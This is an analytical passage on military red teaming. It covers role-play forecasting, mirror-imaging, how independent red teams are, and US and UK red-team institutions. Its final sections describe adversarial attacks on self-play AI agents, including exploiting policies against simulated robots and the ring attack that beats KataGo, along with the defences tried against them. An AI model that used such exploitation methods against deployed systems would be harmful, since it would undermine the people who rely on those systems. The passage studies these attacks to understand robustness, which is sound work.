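People who have to predict an opponent are usually told to imagine themselves in the opponent's position. Heuer thought that imagining another leader's reactions was not enough, and that analysts had to act the part in a group, with other people playing the other parties. This was his judgement as a practitioner, and the forecasting researchers Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong tested it.

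Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, compared three ways of forecasting the decisions made in eight real disputes. He gave people a description of a dispute with the names disguised and asked them to choose the most likely decision from a short list. He discarded the answers of anyone who recognised the case. Some students used their own judgement, and experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, also made forecasts. Other students played the roles of the parties and dealt with one another until they reached a decision, which Green counted as their forecast.

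In *Role thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2009) then used nine disputes to test the advice to put oneself in the other party's shoes. They asked 27 naval postgraduate students, whom they classed as experts, and 103 second-year university students to think about how each party would see the situation before making a forecast.

| Method | Number of forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing at random | – | 28% |
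| Students using unaided judgement (eight disputes) | 354 | 31% |
| Game theory experts (eight disputes) | 101 | 31% |
| Naval postgraduates thinking about roles (nine disputes) | 101 | 31% |
| Students thinking about roles (nine disputes) | 107 | 33% |
| Students acting out the roles (eight disputes) | 105 | 62% |

Across the nine disputes, acting out the roles gave correct forecasts 60% of the time. Thinking about roles was hardly better than guessing, and the naval officers' experience did not help. Game theorists with more than five years in the field did slightly worse than newcomers. These results differed from the expectations of 77 people with an interest in conflicts, whom Green and Armstrong polled before some of Green's talks. Their median guess was that game theorists would get 50% right and students acting out the roles 40%.

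Accuracy improved further when Green took the most common decision among the groups that had acted out each dispute. That decision was correct for seven of the eight disputes, compared with three for the most common answer among the game theorists.

Acting out the roles probably helps because each party's decision depends on what the others do, and one person has trouble keeping track of several sets of reactions. If so, the method does not work by removing mirror-imaging. The students who played Iraqi and Syrian officials presumably knew little about either government and brought their own values to the roles. They did well anyway, perhaps because the situation left the real officials few choices.

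The experiments provide only limited evidence about war, because only one of the eight disputes came close to one. In 1975 Syria began filling a reservoir on the Euphrates, which cut the flow of water to Iraq, and both countries massed troops on the border. Nine out of ten role-playing groups correctly predicted that Syria would release more water. But so did six of the eight game theorists, and with so few forecasts the difference could easily be due to chance. The other seven disputes were about matters such as nurses' pay, a company takeover and the sale of appliances in supermarkets.

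The lists of possible decisions are a bigger problem. Green drew up most of them after the disputes had ended, so the players always had the correct answer in front of them. Red's players in an exercise have no such list, so they have to think of the strike before they can choose it. Projecting their own side's procedures onto the enemy makes the strike harder to think of.

Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, adds that the method works best when two parties are responding to a large change, which fits the opening of a war quite well. Armstrong also recommends that the players be somewhat similar to the people they represent. This is harder to arrange when American officers play a foreign general, and it matters when choosing a red team.

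The experiments are therefore good evidence that a general who wants to predict an enemy's decision should have people role-play it instead of asking one officer to imagine it. They provide little evidence about how a battle would go. They also count against relying on a single role-play, because even in these simpler cases an individual group was wrong more than a third of the time, yet a large exercise usually has one Red team and fights the war once.

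### An enemy without limits

Someone who has learned to distrust mirror-imaging may overcorrect and imagine an enemy who does not mind losses at all, which in the invented example means a *k* of 0. Blue would then conclude that no threat could stop the strike and might not make one, although a Red with a *k* of 0.2 would reconsider if it expected losses above 36. An opposing force that plays an enemy indifferent to losses will waste its units in attacks that a real commander would refuse to order, and Blue will train to meet those attacks.

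Abbe reviews the psychological research on mirror-imaging, with China in mind. People tend to project their own thoughts onto those they see as similar, and to fall back on stereotypes for those they see as different. Telling Red's players that the enemy is very foreign could therefore replace mirror-imaging with stereotyping.

In one of the studies that Abbe describes, Shira Mor and colleagues asked American and British students to estimate the values of Chinese students. They exaggerated the differences, especially how much the Chinese students put the group before the individual. When the researchers first encouraged a little projection, by prompting American adults to think about what they had in common with a Chinese student, the adults' estimates became more accurate.

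The American occupation authorities in Iraq made the opposite error in 2003. They assumed that senior members of the ruling Baath Party were true believers loyal to Saddam Hussein, and purged them. Abbe considers this assumption one reason for the purge, which made a stable transition much harder. She warns against making the same assumption about Chinese soldiers, since some may join the Communist Party mainly to advance their careers.

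Asking people to consider the other side's view does not reliably help. Joshua Kertzer and colleagues ran survey experiments in the United States and China in 2016, using imagined confrontations in the South China Sea and near Hawaii. Respondents in both countries thought their own side was acting defensively and the other offensively. The researchers asked some of them to think first about how the other side saw things. The Americans in this group became more willing to answer a conciliatory step with one of their own, but the Chinese became more inclined to escalate, because they took American restraint as a sign of weakness.

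The respondents were members of the public, and officials with access to intelligence might react differently. American opinion has also changed since 2016. The share of Americans who called China an enemy peaked at 42% in 2024, and Abbe suspects that Americans might now respond more as the Chinese respondents did. Even so, the result suggests that telling a Red player to see the world through Chinese eyes may not be enough, because the player may then see a hostile America and become more aggressive than the real commander would be.

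### When the enemy really is similar

Enemies do reason as Blue does to some extent, and to that extent mirror-imaging is harmless. Abbe cites a study that gave Americans and Chinese people 12 tests of thinking and perception and found very few differences. Loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, appears in many cultures. Brennan Deveraux and Joshua Arostegui found that the American and Chinese armies have much in common in how they think about the role of land forces, operations that combine several services, and realistic training. An American officer who plays a Chinese one will therefore get some things right by doing the job as he learned it.

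The research is less useful for estimating the number that mattered most in the invented example. Loss aversion tends to be stronger in societies that are more individualistic and in those that are more accepting of hierarchy. Americans are generally more individualistic than Chinese people but less accepting of hierarchy. These differences have opposite effects, so they don't settle which country should mind losses more. A population's average loss aversion also doesn't show how many ships its government would give up for Taiwan.

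Abbe reports that Western scholars have mostly treated nuclear and conventional weapons as separate, whereas Chinese strategy increasingly treats them as parts of one whole. In an exercise, a Red staff that follows the Western approach might plan for the two separately and never consider a move that combines them.

Some evidence also suggests that Americans are especially prone to project. In one experiment, a "director" told each participant to move objects around a grid but could not see all of the objects. About 65% of the Americans either asked which object the director meant or moved the wrong one, while only one Chinese participant did so. But a similar experiment found much the same biases in British and Taiwanese participants, and results from moving objects around a grid may not apply to war.

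A planner who assumes the enemy reasons as he does will predict correctly whenever the two sides happen to be alike, so a record of correct predictions is not good evidence that he understands the enemy. *Mind or Message?* (2026) reports that language models judged a partner's priorities better when their own happened to match, so they can look perceptive for the same reason. Software that has interacted only with copies of itself would be an extreme case. A planner's understanding is tested when the enemy differs, and by then years of correct predictions may have made him confident.

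It is safest to assume an enemy will reason as we do when physics or geography leaves everyone the same few choices. Any country's missile needs enough range to reach its target, and any landing force needs a beach. It is much riskier to assume that another government wants what ours wants, or would make the same sacrifices to get it.

Abbe recommends *perspective seeking*, by which she means looking for information that could prove an assumption wrong instead of trying harder to imagine the other side. Heuer's technique of thinking backwards is one way to decide what to look for. The planner supposes that the unexpected event has already happened and works out what must have led to it. Blue's planners, who had ruled out the full strike, would have to explain why Red launched it. Perhaps Red had been replacing its losses more cheaply than they thought, or its leader had staked his reputation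 on hitting back, or its pilots had been practising without radios. Each of these would leave traces that Blue could look for before the attack.

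## Red-team independence and its limits

Looking for evidence against a plan may embarrass the person who approved it, so armed forces often give the job to a separate group and call it independent. But a group can be independent in some ways and not others, and five questions help identify those ways.

- **Who appoints and pays the team?** The Defense Science Board gives the example of a red-team member who has to challenge the chief engineer. He has worked two levels below the chief engineer and expects to work for him again.
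- **Whom does it report to?** If the team reports only to the manager whose programme it criticises, the manager can decide that nobody else needs to hear the criticism.
- **Who can overrule it?** This matters most for an opposing force, which has to act as well as write. Van Riper could put what he liked in his report on Millennium Challenge 2002, but he could not stop control from bypassing him during the event.
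- **What may it see?** Some teams get Blue's designs and plans, while others get only what an outsider could find.
- **Does anybody have to answer its findings?** The Institute of National Security's *Shattering the Echo Chamber* (2025), a policy paper from Vanderbilt University, proposes that leaders should either change their strategy or give a clear reason for rejecting the team's advice.

An outsider can check all five from charters, budgets and exercise rules, without having to judge whether the team's members are open-minded.

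It also matters whom the team is independent of. One of the Defense Science Board's examples of a successful red team comes from 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. The State Department had drafted a reply to a letter from Khrushchev, and several advisers disliked the draft. President Kennedy sent two of them, his brother Robert and his counsel Ted Sorensen, into another room to write an alternative, and he signed theirs. Both men depended on the president for their jobs, but they were independent of the State Department, whose draft they were challenging, and the president, who would make the decision, listened to them.

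### Too close or too far away

The Defense Science Board's 2003 task force concluded that much of the difficulty lies in balancing a team's independence against its contact with Blue.

A red team that is too close to the bureaucracy can be "captured" by it, or can capture itself by trying to work out what the sponsor really wants to hear. A team that is too distant may never reach decision-makers. If it seldom talks to Blue, Blue will treat it as one more critic on the sidelines. The Board remarked that the Pentagon did not need to pay for such critics because there were already plenty.

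Some of the Board's other causes of failure have little to do with distance. Some teams do not take the assignment seriously. Task force members said they had rarely received a clear statement of the objective on the red teams they had served on. Other teams leak their findings and lose the confidence of the people they advise. A team that plays the enemy may also be too weak or engage in mirror-imaging.

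Some invented numbers illustrate the trade-off. A flaw in a plan gets fixed only if the red team finds it, reports it and persuades Blue to act. Suppose a team that never meets Blue finds 30% of the flaws, reports 95% of those, and gets Blue to fix 20% of what it reports. About 6% of the flaws get fixed. A team in Blue's own office might find 80% of the flaws, dare to report only 30% of those, and get Blue to fix 60% of what it reports, so only about 14% get fixed.

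If the team in Blue's office answered to somebody else, and so reported 90% of what it found, the total would rise to 43%. Independence mainly makes a team more willing to report flaws, while contact with Blue helps it find them and get them fixed. The two conflict less than they seem to, because a team can work with Blue's engineers every day without taking its pay or orders from their manager.

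Most of the Board's advice for success is consistent with this. It recommends "top cover", meaning support from someone senior enough to protect the team and ensure that others take its findings seriously, though they need not accept them. It also recommends choosing staff carefully, since many talented people have the wrong temperament for the work. It warns that organisations often call in a red team only after they have spent too much to change course, but that a harsh team that arrives too early can kill a promising idea. The Board thought that an organisation's culture might matter most, and that the organisations most in need of red teams often have cultures hostile to them.

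### The submarine security programme

The best-regarded American programme, the Navy's search for threats to its own missile submarines, has for decades had both close contact with the submarine force and a patron outside it. According to the Defense Science Board, its staff could see the details of the force and were free to criticise. They answered directly to a senior official outside the submarine programme's management who had the power to order corrections. They worked closely with the intelligence agencies but were not subordinate to them.

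The Defense Science Board's *Capability Surprise* (2009) adds that the programme had a "fenced and inviolate budget", and that the Navy removed the usual security barriers for those involved. These arrangements give a team protection that a sympathetic boss cannot, because they prevent an annoyed manager from cutting off its money or information.

The programme also had what the Board calls a "shadow" customer, the part of the Navy that hunted enemy submarines. A method that could find an American submarine might also find a Soviet one, so at least some officers had a reason to welcome bad news about American submarines, an advantage few red teams have.

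In the mid-1980s its work turned towards evaluating the intelligence agencies' findings, and later it took on terrorism and the security of submarines in port. During the Cold War the submarines had to survive for hours, long enough to deter a nuclear exchange. Afterwards the Navy thought in terms of days or months, which gives an enemy much longer to search.

The Board wrote in 2009 that the programme had made the force more resilient and that the submarines' design and operations kept changing in response to the programme's findings. Neither of the Board's descriptions gives an example of a weakness the programme found, presumably because the examples are secret. The Navy kept paying for the programme for over 35 years, which is decent evidence that senior people found the work useful. It is weaker evidence that the programme found the most important weaknesses, since no war has tested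 the submarines.

Because the programme relies on physics, it also suits independent engineers, who do not need to know how a Soviet admiral thinks. An opposing force commander has to decide what the admiral would do, so the programme's success is not strong evidence that the same arrangements would produce a realistic enemy in an exercise.

### Missile defence and the Air Force

By 2003 the American missile defence agencies had tried several kinds of red team over almost two decades.

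Some red teams, which had little contact with Blue, worked out which decoys and other aids an enemy might use to get its missiles through. Their findings usually went into the "evaluate-to" threats, against which the agency would assess the system. The engineers designed the system against a separate set of "design-to" threats, which came from intelligence. The Board found that, because of this separation, the red teams' work tended to have little effect.

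Other teams studied the system itself and looked for weaknesses to exploit, including mistakes in Blue's assumptions about the threat. These teams had to exchange details with Blue continuously, and the Board had the impression that the agencies had found this hard to sustain despite good intentions. The agency's director at the time was trying to improve the exchange by concentrating on a few critical issues and using a prominent white team to make the two sides talk.

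Young officers and engineers in the Countermeasures Hands-On Program built countermeasures from commercial parts. The program began after a 1992 Defense Science Board task force worried that the agencies were neglecting simple countermeasures. By 2003 it had completed more than a dozen projects, each with about half a dozen new people. It deliberately chose people with no special knowledge of missile defence to show what an enemy without experts could do. But successful flight tests gave the participants no power over the programme.

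Another team, made up entirely of British citizens, tried to learn as much as possible about the American system from unclassified American sources and any foreign sources, without direct contact with Blue. Here contact would have spoiled the result, because the team was meant to show what a foreigner could find out. Its findings show the minimum that a hostile government could learn, since that government would also have spies. The members also came from a close ally, so they could not be relied on to reason like North Koreans or Iranians.

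The Board thought the 1998 commission under Rumsfeld was perhaps the outside red team with the greatest effect on the missile defence programme. Congress had created it by law, so the Pentagon could not easily ignore it. Outside critics such as Theodore Postol, a professor at MIT, were at least as independent. Postol used photographs and other evidence to analyse how well Patriot missiles had performed in the 1991 Gulf War, but he had no legal mandate.

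The commission's influence does not show that its estimate was accurate. It warned that North Korea or Iran could build a missile able to reach the United States within about five years of deciding to do so. North Korea first tested such a missile in 2017, but outsiders do not know when it decided to build one, so they cannot say whether the estimate was right.

The Air Force Red Team was independent of the offices that ran individual projects and had the money and authority to conduct its own analyses and field tests. It assessed concepts and technology instead of playing an enemy. It also worked with Blue, recommended improvements, and told intelligence agencies what signs might show that an adversary was trying to acquire a new capability.

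| Team | Whom it answered to | What it could see of Blue | Effect the Board reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine security programme | A senior official outside the submarine programme | The details of the force | Continuing changes to design and operations |
| Countermeasures Hands-On Program | The missile defence organisation | Nothing classified | Unclear |
| British citizens' team | The missile defence agency | Open and foreign sources only | None given |
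| 1998 commission | Congress, which created it | The intelligence agencies' data on missile threats | Later red-team work gained acceptance |
| Air Force Red Team | An Air Force directorate separate from the project offices | Enough to recommend improvements | Changes to some programmes |

The Air Force team counted its work a success when its data changed a development plan or a purchase. In one example, the Air Force limited initial production, and a later upgrade gave it a better product. Counting such changes is more useful than counting reports, but it gives the team a reason to find fault, because a team that correctly finds nothing wrong with a sound design gets no credit.

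### What a free Red still lacks

The Institute of National Security suggests that independent red teams with access to senior leaders could have helped to avert or soften the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, the financial crisis of 2008, the surprise over Crimea in 2014 and the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023. It chose these four failures in hindsight and did not compare organisations that had such teams with those that did not. The Israeli case counts against the claim, because Israeli military intelligence had maintained a devil's-advocate unit since the 1970s.

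Independence helps protect a red team from interference. If Red's commander in 2002 had answered to someone above the exercise director, the director could not have quietly sent orders to Red's staff. An independent reviewer is a weaker safeguard because it has no authority over the orders that controllers send during an exercise. One such reviewer was the Defense Adaptive Red Team, which the Pentagon created in June 2001 and whose services included independent assessments of Unified Vision 2001 and Millennium Challenge 2002.

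Even a Red team free from interference has to understand the enemy. *Red Teaming* (Sandoz, 2001) distinguishes threats for which intelligence agencies have evidence, threats that are technically feasible, and threats that arise when a clever enemy adapts. Sandoz had led Red in the first American joint experiment, which was set around 2015 and dealt with hunting mobile missile launchers. He wanted Red to act in line with an adversary's world view and cultural beliefs. Engineers can work out what is technically feasible, but predicting how an enemy will adapt also requires knowing its goals.

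His example is the 1999 war over Kosovo. Serb forces set out decoys and used their air defences sparingly, so NATO could not destroy those defences and its aircraft had to fly at heights that made bombing less accurate. These tactics make sense for a commander who would rather keep his missiles than shoot down a few aircraft. An American officer playing the Serbs with complete freedom might have switched on every radar on the first night.

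(Sandoz and the Defense Science Board agree on much, but they are not two separate witnesses. Theodore Gold, who directed the programme Sandoz worked for, co-chaired the Board's 2003 task force.)

Militaries struggle to acquire knowledge of an enemy and easily lose it. Rosenberg's *Being “Red”*, an article on playing the Soviet side at the Naval War College, pointed out that the US Navy had not fought a capable oceangoing enemy for over four decades. Two generations of officers had served in that time, so few people could have corrected Red's players from experience. The college's *Office of Naval Intelligence Detachment* now supplies intelligence to the college's games, which should help, although Red also inherits any mistakes in that intelligence. *Restoring Priority on Cultural Skill Sets for Modern Military Professionals* argues that the American military has let its skill in understanding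 other cultures decline.

In rare cases, a force can test itself against the enemy's own system. The British captured the German air defence command in Denmark intact in 1945 and flew a full-scale mock raid against it that summer to see how well their radar jamming had worked. The Defense Science Board lists the exercise as a successful red team. But the raid met no German fighters, and most of the system's operators were inexperienced because nobody had attacked the Danish system during the war.

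#### Faults in the simulation

Red's freedom to choose its attack also makes faults in a simulation more important. Suppose Blue would actually win 75% of battles against any of ten attacks, but the simulation's estimate for each attack has a separate random error (normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points). If control picks an attack in advance, the estimate is right on average. If Red knows the simulation well enough to pick the attack that works best in it, Blue's simulated chance of winning averages only about 60%. With a hundred attacks to choose from, the average falls to about 50%.

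Red is doing what a good opponent should when it chooses the best attack, but that attack tends to be one that the simulation overrates, which gives Red an advantage a real enemy wouldn't have. Barring attacks makes Blue look too strong, as in the air base example, while giving Red a free hand in a faulty simulation makes Blue look too weak, and the two errors would cancel out only by coincidence.

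A surprising attack that Red finds in a simulation may also work in reality, so it would be wrong to forbid whatever Red finds. Someone has to check whether the attack really would work, and Red is not the best judge of that.

#### A team with its own argument

Red's members may also be arguing for a position of their own, as Van Riper was in 2002. A Red commander who hopes to discredit a concept has a stake in the result, as does a director who hopes to validate it, and giving the commander more independence will not remove that stake.

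Sponsors can misuse a team as well. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) warns that an uninformed or unscrupulous user may employ red teams selectively for "hatchet jobs". A minister who wants to cancel a project could appoint outsiders known to dislike it, protect them from the project's managers and publish their report. Such a team would pass most of the checks on independence. The misuse shows in the choice of target, so it helps to ask who decides which plans a red team examines and whether the plans the sponsor favours are ever examined.

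### The American and British institutions in 2026

In 2009 the Defense Science Board concluded that nobody in the Pentagon practised robust red teaming of a wide range of American capabilities above the tactical level. This conclusion is in some tension with the report's praise for the submarine programme, though that programme covers only one kind of weapon. The Board wanted a new office to warn of surprises, and wanted its budget protected because it expected much of the Pentagon to "see it as their duty to marginalize" the office.

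The Board did praise the US Army's red-team school at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, which was given the deliberately dull name University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies. Most accounts say that it opened in 2004, although the U.S. Army (2014) gives 2006. Part of its mandate was to help students escape the influence of Western military thought. Its graduates served field commanders and reported to the commander or the chief of staff. This gave them contact with decision-makers and a chance to be heard, but not much independence, because the people who received their criticism of plans also had to approve those plans.

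In October 2020 the director of the Army's red-team school said that the Army would stop funding it in a year and spend its $2.5 million, 1% of what Millennium Challenge cost, on other priorities. Bryce Hoffman, a graduate of the school who sells red-team training, reported the statement in Red Team Thinking's *U.S. Army Moves To Close Red Teaming University* (2020) and blamed President Trump's dislike of dissent and the diversion of defence money to a border wall. The Marine Corps had closed its own red-team school a couple of years earlier.

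A change in military priorities seems a better explanation. According to Coffee or Die Magazine, the Army announced at about the same time that, to prepare for Russia and China, it was closing its Asymmetric Warfare Group, which had studied unconventional enemies. In *Farewell US Army's Red Team, Long Live Red Teaming*, an August 2026 article in The Forge, Garri Hendell likewise writes that support declined as the Army turned from counterinsurgency to large-scale combat. Hendell adds that units in peacetime mostly work on training tasks with clearly defined results, which leave little for a critic to do.

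The Army kept its red-team posts for a while after the school closed. Oren (2026), in *Maximize Your Returns*, reports that in September 2024 the Army, its reserve and the National Guard still had 235 positions for qualified red-team members, though conventional officers no longer received the training as part of their professional education. According to Hendell, the Army formally removed the designated red-team posts from its divisions in September 2025. Some units may continue red teaming informally.

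Oren, a lieutenant colonel in the Army Reserve, wants the Army to reopen a red-teaming school and put trained red teamers in units down to battalions. He notes that the Army's main planning manual mentions red teaming only 10 times in over 400 pages, while the Marine Corps's equivalent mentions it 61 times. But the Marine Corps had closed its school anyway, so the number of mentions is a poor guide to a service's ability to red team. The Army's opposing forces are separate from the red teamers on its staffs, so its training centres can keep skilled opponents while its staffs lose their in-house critics.

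Among the other American services, the Air Force still has its Red Team and the Navy lags behind, according to CIMSEC's *Intel Owns Red*. Oren reports that naval intelligence has since begun the Navy Red Enterprise, an initiative to expand the Navy's use of red teams. He also thinks that red teams should not belong only to intelligence staffs, where most now sit. The submarine programme's rule of working with intelligence without being subordinate to it would support his view.

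British guidance has moved away from independent red teams. Earlier editions of the UK Ministry of Defence's handbook dealt with them, but the 2021 edition, which the ministry still lists, promotes a "red team mindset" that staff can apply to their everyday work. The ministry reasons that formal teams take time and people that busy organisations often lack. It still considers an outside team very effective, and recommends four to eight members, including both experts and intelligent outsiders. It also prefers a team formed for one project, whereas the submarine programme used a standing team.

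Adopting a red-team mindset takes few resources, but it loses most of the benefits of independence. A planner who plays devil's advocate against his own plan still has the same boss and the same information. The UK Ministry of Defence admits that this takes "tricky mental gymnastics". It also acknowledges that a half-hearted challenge can leave people more confident in a flawed plan because the plan appears to have been tested. NATO, which uses the term "alternative analysis", keeps the word "independent" in the definition in its 2017 handbook.

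Britain also has a standing team, the Secretary of State's Office of Net Assessment and Challenge (SONAC), whose patron is the defence secretary. Policy Exchange's *The MoD's newly independent 'net assessment' capability can make a huge difference* (2022) argued that the office could tell him unwelcome truths because it reported directly to him. The think tank had campaigned for such an office, so its optimism is unsurprising. The arrangement also depends on one politician's interest, and defence secretaries change often.

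Modern Civil Service's *Skills* (2023), a government blog post, says that SONAC had a core team of about 25 people and had run almost 40 formal red-team exercises in two and a half years, but does not report how many changed a decision. Pollard, a defence minister, told Parliament in July 2025 that the government had no plans to abolish the office, and named Malcolm Chalmers as the department's Head of Review and Challenge (*Ministry of Defence*, 2025). *Give Process a Chance* (Lester, 2026) calls SONAC's creation a useful attempt to bring stronger strategic thinking into defence, but describes a ministry with fragmented responsibility and often slow decisions.

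## When software plays the enemy

A software opponent has no career that Blue's commander could influence, and it can fight thousands of battles in a night. The simplest kind follows rules that a programmer wrote. Others learn by fighting copies of themselves, and researchers have recently used language models to play the leaders of enemy countries. But people still decide what a software Red may do and what it learns from, so it can be as restricted or as narrow as a human Red.

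### How self-play works

In *self-play*, a software agent trains by competing against current or past copies of itself. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built to train simulated fighter pilots.

1. The agent starts with no skill. At each moment it receives a description of the fight and chooses an action.
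2. It fights many times against saved copies of itself.
3. The training program rewards it for winning and adjusts it, so that it more often chooses actions that led to rewards.
4. Every so often, the program checks what share of its fights the agent wins. Once the share is high enough, the program saves a copy and adds it to the store of opponents.
5. The agent goes on training against the larger store, and meets the more skilled copies more often.

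An agent trained by self-play therefore faces opponents of about its own skill. No human has to supply the tactics, and a fast simulation can run far more fights than a person could in a lifetime. The resulting agents can be very strong. In the online strategy game Generals.io, a self-play agent won 189 of 256 games against the player its community regards as the best ever, according to *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

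An agent can beat every opponent it meets and still have serious weaknesses. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) distinguishes superhuman play (getting better results than strong humans or programs) from perfect play (choosing the best move in every legal position). The difference stays hidden if the positions an agent would misplay never come up.

An agent that trains against a copy of itself may never face some of the attacks that would beat it. Suppose an attack would work but takes ten unusual moves in a row, and the copy tries each of them one time in ten. The copy would complete the attack about once in ten billion games. It would lose most of the games in which it made only the first few of those moves, so training would make the attack even rarer. Both copies also have the same blind spots, so a weakness that neither can exploit never causes a loss.

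Self-play can also cycle through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always plays rock will learn to play paper to beat its last version, then scissors, then rock again. Keeping old copies as opponents helps, because an agent that faces all three will mix its moves. In theory, training against an even mixture of all past versions leads to a *Nash equilibrium* in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. In a fair game, no opponent could then expect to beat the agent more than half the time, however strangely it played. But the theory assumes that the agent can find the best reply at every step. Go has about 10<sup>172</sup> possible positions, so a real agent finds only the best reply among those it has tried.

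### How far this resembles mirror-imaging

The agent's training can have much the same effect as mirror-imaging, even though the agent holds no belief about the enemy and so cannot strictly assume that the enemy reasons as it does.

KataGo, a free program that plays Go far better than any human, does something close to mirror-imaging. When it looks ahead, it uses its own neural network to predict the opponent's replies to each move. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that this is correct during training, because the opponent is also KataGo. When KataGo plays anyone else, the predicted replies are a guess based on how KataGo itself would play.

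A trained network differs from human staff in how it can be corrected and tested. Control's staff in Millennium Challenge 2002 gave up their belief about Red's phones after detailed briefings, whereas a network has to be retrained. But researchers can copy the network and attack it a million times, which they couldn't do with an officer.

Go also leaves less to project onto an enemy. Both players want to win and both see the whole board, so of the four things people project, mainly procedures remain. A war simulation is different, because its designers choose what each side wants. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe a simulated fighter pilot from Lockheed Martin. The part of it that chose between tactics gave equal weight to having the enemy in its gunsight and to being in the enemy's. In the earlier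 invented example, that would roughly correspond to a *k* of 1. Copies of this agent have the same *k*, so it would not learn from them how to fight a pilot who cares much less about being shot down. (Lockheed Martin also trained it against thirty other opponents.)

### The blocker that never stood up

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, tested how much self-play agents had missed in training. They took simulated robots that other researchers had trained against random old versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps. They stopped each robot from learning any further and trained a new opponent only to beat it. Such an opponent is an *exploiting agent*, and research papers call its behaviour an *adversarial policy*. Each new opponent trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% as many as its victim, and could see the victim's actions but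 not the inside of its network.

In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The exploiting agent played the blocker and never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against a runner that could not see the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play opponent | 47% | 78% |
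| Exploiting agent | 86% | 1% |
| Random movements, or none | Under 1% | – |

The blindfolded runner did worse against the ordinary blocker, as expected, but beat the exploiting agent almost every time. The exploiting agent's wins against the sighted runner must therefore have depended on what the runner saw.

The bottom row shows that the runner coped easily with a blocker that twitches at random, even though that behaviour was also unlike anything it met in training. Unfamiliar behaviour alone was therefore not enough to beat it. The exploiting agent won because it had searched for behaviour that this runner could not handle. If testers try a few odd tactics and the system copes, they have learned little about how it would perform against an enemy who studies it.

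The attack did not always work so well. In sumo wrestling, where a robot loses as soon as it falls, the exploiting agent knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell down 88% of the time trying to tackle it, but against two other victims the exploiting agent won only 62% and 45% of its bouts, fewer than ordinary opponents did. The agent did much worse when the robots had four legs, perhaps because it had fewer joints to move and so fewer ways to confuse the victim.

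Gleave and colleagues then retrained the runner against the exploiting agent, whose win rate fell from 87% to around 10%. But a second exploiting agent, trained against the improved runner, won at least as often as the first had, this time by lying down and tripping the runner up.

### Beating KataGo

These robots were not especially good at their games, so a stronger agent might not have had the same weakness. Wang and colleagues tested this with KataGo, which had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one graphics processor.

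The researchers again froze the victim, KataGo, and trained a new attacker against it, beginning with early, weak versions. They also changed the attacker's lookahead so that it predicted KataGo's moves with KataGo's network instead of its own. KataGo still predicted the attacker's moves as if it were playing a copy of itself.

The first attacker got KataGo to end the game too early by passing. It was trained with 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not look ahead. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing early, this attacker lost every game, so they trained another. The second attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

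KataGo looks further ahead when it examines more positions before each move. At 4,096 positions, it is already much stronger than any human, but the second attacker won 97% of 1,000 games against it. At ten million, which takes over an hour a move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

Human amateurs beat the attacker. Those amateurs would lose to professionals, who lose to KataGo, which lost to the attacker. No single ranking can represent this cycle, so a system's place in a league table does not show how it would do against an opponent who had studied it. *Exploitability* is a better measure of that. It is how much more often the best possible opponent would beat the system than it would beat perfect play. In a fair game, an opponent can win at most 50% of the time against perfect play, so the attacker's 97% win rate means that KataGo's exploitability is at least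 47 percentage points, and it could be higher because a better attacker might exist.

A real enemy may not need to query Blue's network as freely as the attacker queried KataGo's, which might require capturing or buying a copy. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the ring attack from game records alone and won over 90% of games against a KataGo program on a public server. The same player also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. The software attacker did much worse against programs it had not trained on, winning 6% of games against one and 3.5% against another.

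Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited these weaknesses. Years of ordinary use are therefore weak evidence that a system has no exploitable weaknesses.

### Defences and retrained attackers

From December 2022, 0.08% of the practice games in KataGo's training run started from positions in which the ring attack was under way. Within months the original attacker had almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against the improved KataGo.

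Tseng, McLean and colleagues studied this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). In the second, the attacker and defender took turns improving for nine rounds. In the third, the researchers built a new Go program with a different type of neural network, in case the usual type was causing the weakness. The table includes one figure from *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' plain-language summary.

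| Defence | Attacker | Positions the defender examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on the known attack, to December 2023 | New trick with two "gift" stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on the known attack, to December 2023 | Retrained ring attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on the known attack, to December 2023 | Retrained ring attacker | 65,536 | 27% |
| Practice on the known attack, to May 2024 | Retrained ring attacker | 65,536 | 56% |
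| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Different type of network | Retrained ring attacker | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games against a defender that examined few positions won only 4% when the defender examined eight times as many. But most of the successful attacks were versions of the same ring, with differences that a human player would hardly notice. The defender learned to stop each attacker it met, usually quickly, but did not learn to defend against the ring in general.

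The computing required also favoured the attackers. Some needed only 5 or 6% of the computing that had gone into the defender. In the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to stop them, which limited how many attacks the defender could practise against.

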